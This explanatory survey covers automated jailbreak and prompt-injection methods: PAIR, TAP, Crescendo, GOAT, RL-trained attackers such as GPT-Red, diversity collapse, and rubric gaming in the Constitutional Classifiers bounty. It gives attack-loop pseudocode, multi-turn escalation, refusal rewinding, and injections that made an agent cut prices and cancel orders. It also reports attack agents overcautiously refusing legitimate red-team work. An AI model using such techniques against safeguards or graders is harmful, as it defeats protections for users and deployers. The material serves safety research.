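    delete candidates that no longer ask for the goal
    for each remaining candidate:
        reply = target(prompt)              # fresh conversation
        score = grader(goal, reply)         # 1 to 10
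        if score is 10: return the prompt
        add prompt, reply and score to the candidate's history
    kept = the w candidates with the highest scores
```

This is one stream of PAIR when $b = 1$ and there is neither kind of deletion. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the full method as a *beam search*, which expands several candidates and keeps only the best few.

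The first deletion happens before the prompts reach the target. The evaluator, a second language model that also does the grading, removes prompts that have drifted from the goal. For example, a revision might ask the help bot to invent a fairy tale in which a wizard reveals a secret word. The bot would probably comply, but it would give the wizard's word instead of its own. Removing such prompts saves calls to the target and excludes some attempts that might have become false passes. The second deletion depends on the scores, and a graded scale is useful here because a prompt that earns a 5 can be kept over one that earns a 1.

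Mehrotra and colleagues used $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The first round can produce 4 calls to the target, the second 16 and each later round 40, for a maximum of 340. Most searches ended long before that. Against GPT-4, the method succeeded on 90% of 50 goals with an average of 28.8 calls, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6. Against Claude 3 Opus, it succeeded on 60% of goals and PAIR on 24%, but it needed about twice as many calls (116 versus 55).

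Mehrotra and colleagues also removed branching and the off-topic filter one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate per goal fell from 84% to 48%. Without the filter, it stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the number of target calls nearly doubled. Branching therefore seems to find more jailbreaks, while the filter mainly reduces the number of calls needed to find them. GPT-4 both steered the search and counted the successes, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the researchers also labelled the outputs by hand and got similar results.

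### Crescendo and GOAT

Crescendo and GOAT each carry out the attack within a single conversation and build on the target's replies. Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo as a manual technique. It opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the target has just written. The user's messages need not contain anything objectionable, so a filter that reads only those messages has little evidence of an attack.

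A small experiment on Llama 2 70B shows how much the earlier turns can matter. Russinovich and colleagues used three requests that led up to a paragraph containing a swear word, and estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", as in "I cannot". With all three requests in order, the probability of compliance was 99.9%. Without the opening request, it dropped to 17.3%. When they kept all three requests but named the word in the last one, instead of only referring back to it, the probability was below 1%. So the build-up was not enough by itself, and the user also had to leave the objectionable part to the target. This is one example on an old model, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure, but the result fits the general account of why the attack works.

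To automate the attack, Russinovich and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of Crescendo with some examples, and put it in this loop:

```
conversation = []      # what the target sees
notes = []             # what the attacker sees
repeat for up to 10 rounds:
    question, summary = attacker(goal, notes, last reply)
    reply = target(conversation + question)
    add question to notes
    if reply is a refusal and there have been fewer than 10 rewinds:
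        mark the question as refused in notes
        go to the next round
    add question and reply to conversation
    score = grader(goal, reply)
    add score and summary to notes
```

The summary is the attacker model's short version of the target's last reply, which keeps the notes brief. When the target refuses a question, the program *rewinds* by deleting the question from the conversation but leaving it in the notes. The attacker model can then avoid asking it again, while the target continues as if nobody had asked it. A person can do the same with the edit button in some chat products, or start a new chat if there is no edit button.

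The grader returns a yes or no, a percentage and an explanation. Sometimes it returned a no even though its explanation said the target had completed the task, on the grounds that the output broke safety rules. A second prompted model therefore reads the explanation and reverses such decisions. This reduced the false negatives but introduced some other mistakes.

On average, 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and ten runs per goal produced at least one success on 49 of 50 goals (98%). In the same comparison, 40% of PAIR's runs succeeded, and it succeeded at least once on 76% of goals. GPT-4 was the attacker, target and grader, and Russinovich and colleagues checked the highest-scoring outputs by hand.

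Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, gave the attacker model more freedom than Crescendo, which has only one plan, gradual escalation. In GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), the attacker model chooses from seven techniques, such as hypothetical scenarios, role-play and mixing the forbidden request with innocent ones. The techniques are written in plain text in the attacker model's instructions, so a tester can add one by describing it. Before every message, the attacker model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress towards the goal, and a strategy. Only the message goes to the target.

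GOAT uses Crescendo's loop without rewinding the conversation or grading replies during it. The attacker model judges its own progress for up to five turns, and a grader then checks whether any reply was unsafe. GOAT therefore makes a third as many language-model calls per turn as Crescendo, by Pavlova and colleagues' count. Because GOAT doesn't rewind, refused messages stay in the conversation, where the target can see them. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) points out that several later systems also leave them there.

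In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, GOAT nearly always opened with a hypothetical scenario, but by the last turn it used a more even mix of attack techniques. With ten conversations per goal, it succeeded at least once on 97% of goals against that model and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo.

It also beat Crescendo on every target, but the comparison limited both methods to five requests. Crescendo was built to escalate slowly and had ten turns in its original tests, and Pavlova and colleagues note that it needs more turns to reach its best performance.

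| | PAIR | Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Automated Crescendo | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's memory | All prompts, replies and scores in one stream | The same, for one branch of the tree | All questions, with summaries and scores of the replies | The whole conversation and its own reasoning |
| Target's memory | None | None | The conversation without refused questions | The whole conversation |
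| Branching | None, but 30 separate streams | 4 revisions of each prompt, best 10 kept | None, but 10 separate runs | None, but up to 10 separate conversations |
| Most target calls per goal | 90 | 340 | 100 | 50 |
| Grader during the attack | Ends the search | Ends the search, ranks the prompts and gives the attacker a score | Gives the attacker a score; a separate judge triggers rewinds | Not used |

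### Which parts matter

All four methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the models they defeated are long out of date. Later researchers have kept most of the parts and studied which ones make the attacks succeed. Published success rates are a poor guide to this, since each team picks its own grader and its own limits on turns and retries. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, on 159 goals from HarmBench under the same limits. Some attacks lost much of their advantage when they had no more attempts than the others, and changing the grader changed the ranking.

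Once the limits and the grader were fixed, how an attack writes its messages explained most of the remaining differences in success. Revising failed messages and deciding when to retry or start over helped moderately. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could do about as well as having a model invent new ones, if the attacker wrote good messages and the program handled retries sensibly. This agrees with Chao and colleagues' finding that PAIR's successes mostly come early in a stream. Zhang and colleagues then combined the best parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack, which outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets.

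*X-Teaming* (2025) combines planning with adaptation. A planner model writes attack plans in sets of ten, and an attacker model carries out each plan within seven turns by default, adjusting its messages to the replies. If the score falls from one stage of the plan to the next, another model suggests improvements to the message and the attacker tries that stage again. The planner can add stages if the plan runs out before the attack succeeds. In the marmalade example, if the score had dropped from 5 for the answer about toast to 2 for the request for a crossword clue, the attacker would have reworded that request and tried again, whereas a script would have gone on to its next message.

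Running a grader after every turn takes a lot of compute, which some methods try to reduce. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) starts a multi-turn attack only when the single-turn version has failed, then returns the combined verdict of several graders to the attacker after each reply. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains an attacker to determine when the target has complied and then end the conversation, with no grader in the loop. This attacker can't exploit a grader's mistakes during the conversation, but it can misjudge whether the target has complied, so someone still has to check the result afterwards.

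### Agents that choose among methods

By 2025 there were so many attacks that researchers used another model to choose among them. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) records how often each attack has succeeded and how many queries it used. For a new goal, it looks up what worked on similar past goals, then uses the record to choose an attack or a combination. This works like the pool of past successes, but it tracks whole attack methods, and it carries the same risk of settling on those that succeeded early. The agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which attacks tool-using AI systems, retrieves common failures as well as successes, so it can also see which mistakes to avoid.

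*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes its goals in plain language. Its library contains more than 45 attacks (including Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Crescendo), over 450 prompt transformations (such as translation or adding a persona) and over 130 scoring methods. The agent picks from these, runs the attacks and writes a report. The operator can then ask it to try something else or concentrate on the partial successes. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, covering 68 goals. That run used only three types of attack and five transformations, and a full assessment takes days.

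Other systems change the attacks themselves. In *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero et al., 2026), the attacker model improves its opening messages, expands the good ones into conversations that can include images, and looks for new strategies along the way. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites its attack strategies between cycles. Its instructions for multi-turn attacks are to script the whole conversation, split it into turns and send them one after another. They also recommend limiting such attacks to about 5–10% of the mix because they are slow.

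When the attacker improvises freely, the tester may be unable to repeat an attack or work out which part of it succeeded. *AMT-X* (2026) therefore divides the conversation into fixed phases, each with its own techniques from a library of 31. The attacker still reads the replies, and an analysis of them determines when the next phase begins. If the help bot reveals its secret word in the third phase, the tester at least knows which techniques were in use.

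An agent may also refuse to write an attack. PAIR succeeded on 69% of goals with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and 88% with Mixtral, a smaller open model. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was hard to get it to format its answers correctly. Pavlova and colleagues avoided refusals by using a helpful-only model, as Sharma and colleagues did, but outside testers often don't have one. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the Dreadnode agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because the model behind it mistakes the operator's goal for a harmful one. He also said that heavily safety-trained models decline to write attacks on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. For the Llama Scout test, his team used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and grader.

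## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and what it learns about a target goes into its prompt. When the conversation with the help bot ends, the attacker model is no better at the next goal unless the program copies notes or past successes into the next prompt. With reinforcement learning, the program rewards the attacker model for successful attacks and updates its weights so that similar attacks become more likely, whatever the next goal is.

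An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning has to make thousands of attempts in training, but afterwards it may need only a few for each new goal. The tester also loses some control, because the effect of a weight update is harder to inspect than a prompt, which anyone can read and edit. When OpenAI trained an attacker this way to test its Atlas browser agent, it argued that the process resembles how human attackers work, since they also try strategies, learn from the outcomes and repeat what succeeds.

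### One round of training

Most of the projects below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024 for training models on mathematics. One round goes like this:

1. The program samples a batch of goals. Suppose one of them is to get the secret word "marmalade" out of the help bot.
2. The attacker model writes several attacks on each goal. Its sampling is random, so the attacks differ.
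3. The program runs each attack on the target.
4. The grader scores each output, and the program turns the score into a reward.
5. The program compares each reward with the others for the same goal. The result is the attack's *advantage*.
6. The program adjusts the weights so that attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. The next round starts with the adjusted attacker.

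For a group of $G$ attacks on one goal, with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attack $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Say a success earns 1, a failed attack earns 0, and an output so badly formatted that the program can't find an attack in it earns −0.2. Four attempts on the help bot might turn out as follows:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
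|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a crossword clue | The bot gives the word away | 1 | +1.71 |
| Asks for the word directly | The bot declines | 0 | −0.43 |
| Claims to have forgotten the word | The bot declines | 0 | −0.43 |
| Writes an essay about toast, with no message to the bot | The program has nothing to send | −0.2 | −0.85 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so the crossword attack gets $(1 - 0.2)/0.47$, or about 1.71.

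Because each attack's reward is compared with the others in its group, a success counts for more when it is rare. If one attack in four succeeds and the others earn 0, the successful attack has an advantage of 1.73. If three succeed, each has an advantage of only 0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A fixed target becomes less useful for training as the attacker masters it, and a target that no attack succeeds against is useless for training. The advantage depends only on the reward, so a false pass reinforces an attack as much as a real success does.

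The update limits how far one round can move the model. For each token of each attack, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the crossword attack has nothing more to gain once its tokens have become 20% more likely, so one lucky success can't change the attacker very much.

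The same method works for multi-turn attacks. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), the attacker model writes all the messages from the goal alone, and the program delivers them one at a time, which makes this a scripted attack in the earlier sense. A single reward covers the whole conversation, so the harmless opening gets the same advantage as the message that extracts the answer. That is reasonable if the opening helped the last message succeed, but the method doesn't distinguish a useful opening from one that made no difference.

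### GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI attacker, also called GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, and they call it the largest published safety run of its type.

Most of that training was on *prompt injection*, in which someone gives a model an instruction it shouldn't follow. The instruction may be harmless in itself, unlike the forbidden questions in the earlier sections, but it is an attack because its author has no authority to give it. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker tries to override the developer's instructions with a chat message, as with the help bot and its secret word. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red also had some training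 on content-policy jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content out of a model.

GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, training against a group of defender models that were themselves learning to resist it. Suppose a defender is planning a picnic from recipes on the web. The training program picks a point where an attack could enter, perhaps a recipe page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting ten jars of marmalade onto the shopping list. GPT-Red gets a little of the context, usually the user's last message and the original page. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs, checks that the attack is allowed, inserts it into the page and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red gets a reward if the marmalade ends up on the list, and the defender gets one if it ignores the instruction and finishes the list properly.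 The program then updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to generalise to models, agents and test set-ups not used in its training, to find different types of attack for the same goal, and to produce only valid attacks. A real attacker can edit their own recipe page but not how the defender's search tool works, so GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few files without special privileges. Code and language models check each submission, and an invalid attack receives no reward.

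GPT-Red still uses the adaptive loop from the previous section within each round. It can send drafts to the defender, see how it responds, and write code that tests many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues tested this set-up with an untrained attacker and found that refining drafts one after another succeeded more often than the same number of independent tries, especially with a large budget. Chao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PAIR did worse with long streams of revisions than with many short ones. The newer attacker can probably make better use of a long record of failures, and it gets more detailed feedback.

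In smaller self-play runs, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so they had not simply forgotten old attacks while learning new ones. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did worse against defenders it hadn't trained against.

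#### Results on prompt injection

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI reran a 2025 red-teaming challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios were all indirect prompt injections and differed from those GPT-Red had trained on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Training doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.5, without any special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could test drafts on the target, though GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and the challenge couldn't measure this because it supplied the scenarios.

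GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

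OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results vary widely by test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a repeat of the indirect challenge, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on harder attacks and scenarios that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of the strongest attacks worked over 90% of the time on GPT-5 and under 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

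GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red's low success rates against it are expected and don't show how the model would fare against an attacker that uses different methods. The human-written attacks from the 2025 challenge are more independent evidence. None of them worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But these were old attacks written for other models, and nobody revised them when they failed.

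#### Content policy and longer conversations

All of these success rates are for prompt injection. For the content-policy jailbreaks, GPT-Red starts from a user conversation and tries to steer it towards forbidden help. Some of these attacks are a single message, and others build up over several turns before the harmful request. The reward comes from a rubric that measures how close the output is to a maximally harmful answer, with filters against two easy ways of scoring well. Wallace and colleagues report only that GPT-Red had "non-trivial" success in all its training settings, which include these jailbreaks. They don't report how often the jailbreaks worked or how the multi-turn attacks compared with single messages.

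OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and content-policy jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers find easy. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for all the variations, a task that suits its persistence. GPT-Red is therefore strong evidence that training can produce a better attacker, but weak evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks.

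### Goals described in plain language

GPT-Red needed many purpose-built environments. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small model could learn to pursue a new goal from a description alone. Most earlier trained attackers got their reward from a content-safety classifier, which recognises insults and threats but may miss failures such as code that imports a nonexistent software package. An attacker trained on such a classifier may also learn to provoke only one kind of failure, such as swearing, since that earns as much reward as any other.

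Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. They used 15 goals for training, most about offensive text, and kept six about code and software for testing. For each goal, a large language model listed specific examples and ways of disguising the request. Combining these gave 36,220 different prompts for training the attacker. For example, if the goal were to get paper-folding instructions from an assistant that mustn't give them, one prompt might tell the attacker to ask how to fold a paper frog while posing as a teacher.

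The same large model wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for each training goal. For the origami goal, one question might be whether the output describes a fold in enough detail to follow. The model based these rubrics on the description of the goal, whereas the rubrics for Constitutional Classifiers came from unguarded answers. A judge model used the rubric to decide whether each attack had succeeded, and the rewards were 1, 0 and −0.2, as in the example above. Each attack was a single message.

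The attacker, Qwen3-8B, is a small open model with ordinary safety training. Its success rate on the training goals rose from 33.89% to 85%, so testers who don't have a helpful-only model may be able to train a model that would otherwise refuse to write attacks. But a language model using the same kind of rubric assigned both the training rewards and the final grades, so some of the gain may come from the attacker learning to satisfy the rubrics.

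The tests on unseen goals avoid this problem because garak's own detectors graded them and played no part in training. These detectors are mostly simple programs that search text for patterns. The version that did best in validation succeeded in 29.35% of attempts, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. The attacker therefore learned something general, but much less than one might infer from the jump to 85%. On some unseen goals, success peaked before training ended, which Padmakumar and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

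The detectors produce both false positives and false negatives. The malware detector checks only whether the output contains code, so it accepts harmless code, and it missed some programs in languages it doesn't cover. On a few goals every attack failed, trained or not, because the automatically written examples no longer matched what the detector checks for. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human grading, but judging these outputs takes specialist knowledge.

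On the training goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Google's Gemma 3 than to Qwen3-8B, but this pattern didn't hold for unseen goals.

### Training the grader as well

Both of these projects keep the scoring rules fixed while the attacker changes. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train three models in turn: an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that grades the defender's outputs. They argue that a fixed evaluator can't give reliable guidance for long, because judging harm depends so much on context.

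The evaluator sorts outputs into unsafe answers, plain refusals and safe answers that help the user in some other way. If the forbidden question is how to fold a crane, a safe and helpful answer might be to suggest visiting an origami club. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful answer, so it can't get the top score by refusing everything. Several other models label the attacker's attacks and the defender's outputs, and the evaluator is trained to match the majority label.

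The attacker starts from 200 requests in HarmBench and learns to wrap each in a single, more persuasive message. Its reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i + R_{\mathrm{sem}} - P_{\mathrm{div}}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for the result against the $i$-th defender and $w_i$ is that defender's weight. There are several defenders because Tan and colleagues add models from other families to the one they are training. The attacker earns $R_{\mathrm{sem}}$ if another language model finds that the message still asks for the original thing, so an attack that turns a question about cranes into one about swans loses this part. $P_{\mathrm{div}}$ is a penalty for resembling earlier successes.

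Over 16 rounds of training, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against Nemotron Nano, a small NVIDIA model. Against a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, it rose only from 13% to 32%. GPT-5.2 graded these tests, so the gains don't depend on the evaluator's verdicts. After ten rounds, attacks from the JailbreakBench collection succeeded against the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and its scores on maths, science and coding tests barely changed.

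The evaluator's accuracy depended on its size. The 14-billion-parameter version started at 97.0% and ended at 98.2%, while the 4-billion-parameter version rose only from 48.2% to 56.2%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors could build up over the rounds, since each model trains on the others' outputs. Training an evaluator alongside the attacker doesn't by itself make it a good evaluator, and the largest model hardly needed the extra training.

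Published success rates can't rank these three projects either, but their designs are easier to compare:

| | GPT-Red | Padmakumar and colleagues | TriPlay-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Mostly prompt injection, some forbidden content | Any goal described in words; 15 in training | Forbidden content; 200 starting requests |
| Source of reward | Programs, judge models and rubrics | Five generated questions per goal, answered by a judge model | An evaluator that also learns, plus terms for meaning and variety |
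| Opponents in training | Many defenders that also learn | One fixed target | One defender that also learns, with other models alongside |
| Main source of variety | Defenders with different weaknesses | Thousands of different input prompts | Changing opponents and a penalty for similarity |
| Evidence of transfer | New scenarios and a live agent | Unseen goals, with a modest gain | Weak against one of the two models in a later test |
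| Length of attack | Mostly one message, some multi-turn | One message | One message |

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Training for success alone tends to make an attacker repeat whatever works best. Suppose role-play defeats the safeguards on 60% of paper-folding questions and translation defeats them on the other 40%, and nothing in a question shows which will work. An attacker that uses role-play for a share $s$ of its attempts, and translation for the rest, succeeds at a rate of

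$$0.6s + 0.4(1 - s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

This is highest when $s = 1$, so the training pushes the attacker towards using role-play every time. It then succeeds on 60% of attempts, but it never succeeds on 40% of the questions, however often it tries. An attacker that chose at random between the two approaches would succeed on only 50% of attempts, but with ten attempts per question it would succeed at least once on 99.9% of questions. Training has raised the success rate per attempt but lowered the share of questions on which the attacker ever succeeds, and the tester would no longer find the second weakness.

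The loss is hard to reverse because the attacker learns only from attacks it writes. Once translation makes up 1% of its attempts, about 96% of groups of four attempts contain no translation attack, so the attacker would rarely be rewarded for translation even if translation started to work better.

Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, with their attacker's questions about being invisible. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured it in a newer set-up, where the attacker and one defender are trained alternately and the attacker is rewarded only for success. After 12 rounds, the attacks on a single goal had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread in three separate runs. The attacks were still becoming more successful, so a tester who watched only the success rate would have missed the narrowing.

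A narrow attacker also trains a defender poorly. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the defender trained with it struggled against well-known jailbreaks of other kinds, possibly because it had seen such a narrow range of attacks. The usual remedy for this kind of collapse is to encourage randomness in the choice of each token, but that didn't help much here. An attacker can word the same story in many ways, but a target that has learned to resist that story will resist all of them.

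#### Rewarding variety

A diversity reward pays the attacker for being different as well as successful. Tan and colleagues compare each successful attack with a pool of earlier ones, using both the overlap in wording and the similarity of the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For a similarity of $x$, the penalty grows as

$$e^{kx} - 1, \qquad k = \ln\tfrac{11}{6}$$

before weighting. It is about 0.35 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 for an exact copy, so near-copies lose disproportionately more.

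They then removed the penalty, the training loop with the other two roles, or both. The diversity score in this table is close to 0 when all the attacks are nearly the same:

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron Nano | Success against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
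| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained with neither ended up with practically one attack, which worked almost every time on the first model and almost never on the second. The full system's attacks were more varied, but only 6.6% succeeded against the second model. Tan and colleagues describe the full system's success against both models as high, but for the second model it is high only relative to the other attackers' results.

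Padmakumar and colleagues tried a different diversity reward, which rewarded the attacker for writing attacks unlike a reference set from the untrained model. In one configuration, it slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised both variety and success on the unseen ones. When they added this reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. They weighted the two rewards equally and lacked the compute to try other weightings, so a smaller diversity reward might have worked. In an earlier account of its own work, OpenAI noted that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

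The effect of a diversity reward also depends on how it measures difference. Measures based on wording or embeddings would treat role-play about a chef and role-play about a pirate as quite different attacks, although a target that resists one will probably resist the other. *CoFiBreak* therefore distinguishes variety of strategy from variety of content, and trains its multi-turn attacker with two complementary diversity rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also suggests rewarding strategies the attacker has not used recently, though this requires a reliable way to tell strategies apart.

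Changing the opponents may preserve more variety than any penalty. In the TriPlay-RL comparison, removing the loop reduced variety far more than removing the penalty did. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine different defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests that it had searched for each defender's particular weakness. Tava's defender also kept learning, but his attacker still lost over a third of its variety. He used only one defender, so an attacker may need several opponents with different weaknesses, not just one that improves.

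## Rubric gaming in the Constitutional Classifiers tests

An attacker that searches for weaknesses can find them in the grader as well as in the target. The bug bounty on prototype Constitutional Classifiers paid people for high rubric scores, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best attackers had mainly exploited the grading. The project's automated pipeline for writing training data also produced many false passes.

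### What gaming is

Rubric gaming means raising the grader's score by exploiting how it scores, without a matching gain in useful compromise. The definition compares two attempts. Let $s$ be the score of an output and $u$ its usefulness, both as a share of what an unguarded answer would get. An attacker who changes the attack has gamed the rubric if

$$\Delta s > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta u \approx 0$$

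and the score rose because of the way the grader awards points. A single output with a high $s$ and a low $u$ is a false pass, but gaming is only one way to get a false pass.

The wider machine learning term for rubric gaming is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for a model that exploits a badly specified reward during training. It also mentions earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the program that checked the rubric.

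*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two kinds of gap that let a poor answer score well: missing criteria and criteria stated too loosely. If the rubric for folding a paper crane has no topic for the order of the folds, an answer with its steps shuffled loses no points. If one topic says only "reverse fold", a remark that reverse folds are tricky may earn the point. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) looks for such gaps by giving a language model the rubric and asking for an answer that satisfies it but is poor in every respect the rubric doesn't cover. If the answer is still good, the rubric has few gaps.

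Three other things are easy to confuse with gaming. The first is an accidental grading error, where the score is wrong but nobody was trying to cause the error. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of grading jailbreaks, most of them using the same language model as judge, and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially. Some errors therefore come from how a grader is built, regardless of what the attacker does. An accidental error can become gaming if an attacker notices it and starts to rely on it.

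Another case is a weak but real compromise. If the target explains how to make a bird base and then stops, and the grader awards 1 topic out of 12, the low score correctly reflects how little use the answer is. The only risk is that someone reports the attempt as a full success.

The last is a real compromise that reduces the target's capability. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a word problem about two workers whose pay is measured in kilograms of cargo. The model solved a harmless version correctly, finding a difference of 20 kilograms, but refused a version about drug trafficking. After a jailbreak, it answered the second version in detail but got 7 kilograms, because it applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments. This answer would probably score well on a rubric that listed the pay rates, the rises and the number of shipments. The score would be too high, but the attacker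 did get past the safety training, and an attack that disturbed the model less might have produced the right answer. When an attacker games a rubric, there may have been nothing to get past, because the target would have given the same output to anybody.

### Borderline outputs

The definition is easier to test on outputs that don't clearly belong to one category. In each row of this table, the forbidden question is how to fold a paper crane, and the grader gave a passing score.

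| Output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty pages on origami with complete crane instructions scattered through them | Real compromise | A patient reader can fold the crane |
| Correct instructions for a paper heron that differ from a crane's only in the last two folds | Somewhere between a weak compromise and a full one | It depends on whether the reader can work out the last two folds |
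| Crane instructions that the attacker had mostly typed into the prompt | Gaming, for the copied parts | The attacker already had them |
| A general guide that names most of the crane's folds but never gives their order | Gaming or an honest mistake | It depends on how the attacker arrived at the prompt |
| A history of origami that ends by asking the grader for full marks | Gaming | The request raised the score and helped nobody fold anything |

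In the public demo of February 2025, one of the four participants who passed all eight questions had to put parts of the answer into the prompt to pass the last question. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for calling that participant's jailbreak only borderline universal.

The general guide is harder to classify because the transcript alone doesn't show what the participant intended. A participant who asked a vague question hoping to collect topics was gaming the rubric. Another might have asked the same question because the target had blocked everything more specific, and been surprised when the answer passed.

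A tester who can't tell what the attacker intended can run the same prompt on a helpful-only model. If that output is equally useless, the safeguards weren't the cause. The tester then has to check whether the prompt still contains the original question, because an elaborate cipher can also make an unguarded model's answer useless. The likely cause is lost capability if the question is still there in cipher, and gaming or a mistake if it is missing.

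### How the bounty worked

Sharma and colleagues ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. About 800 people applied, and a language model scored their answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 participants, most of whom had tried to jailbreak language models before. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

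The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find one strategy that would get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them all. They also received a description of how the safeguards worked. The prototype safeguards would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, including many harmless questions.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into equal time slots and counted a participant as working in every slot with at least one query. They chose the slot length using the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, so the estimate will be too high if they exaggerated their hours. The paper's abstract says "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of the interval.

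A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. An answer counted once it reached half the average rubric score of a helpful-only model. A higher score earned nothing extra, so once an answer had passed, a participant had more to gain from getting another one to pass than from improving it. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, but not their scores.

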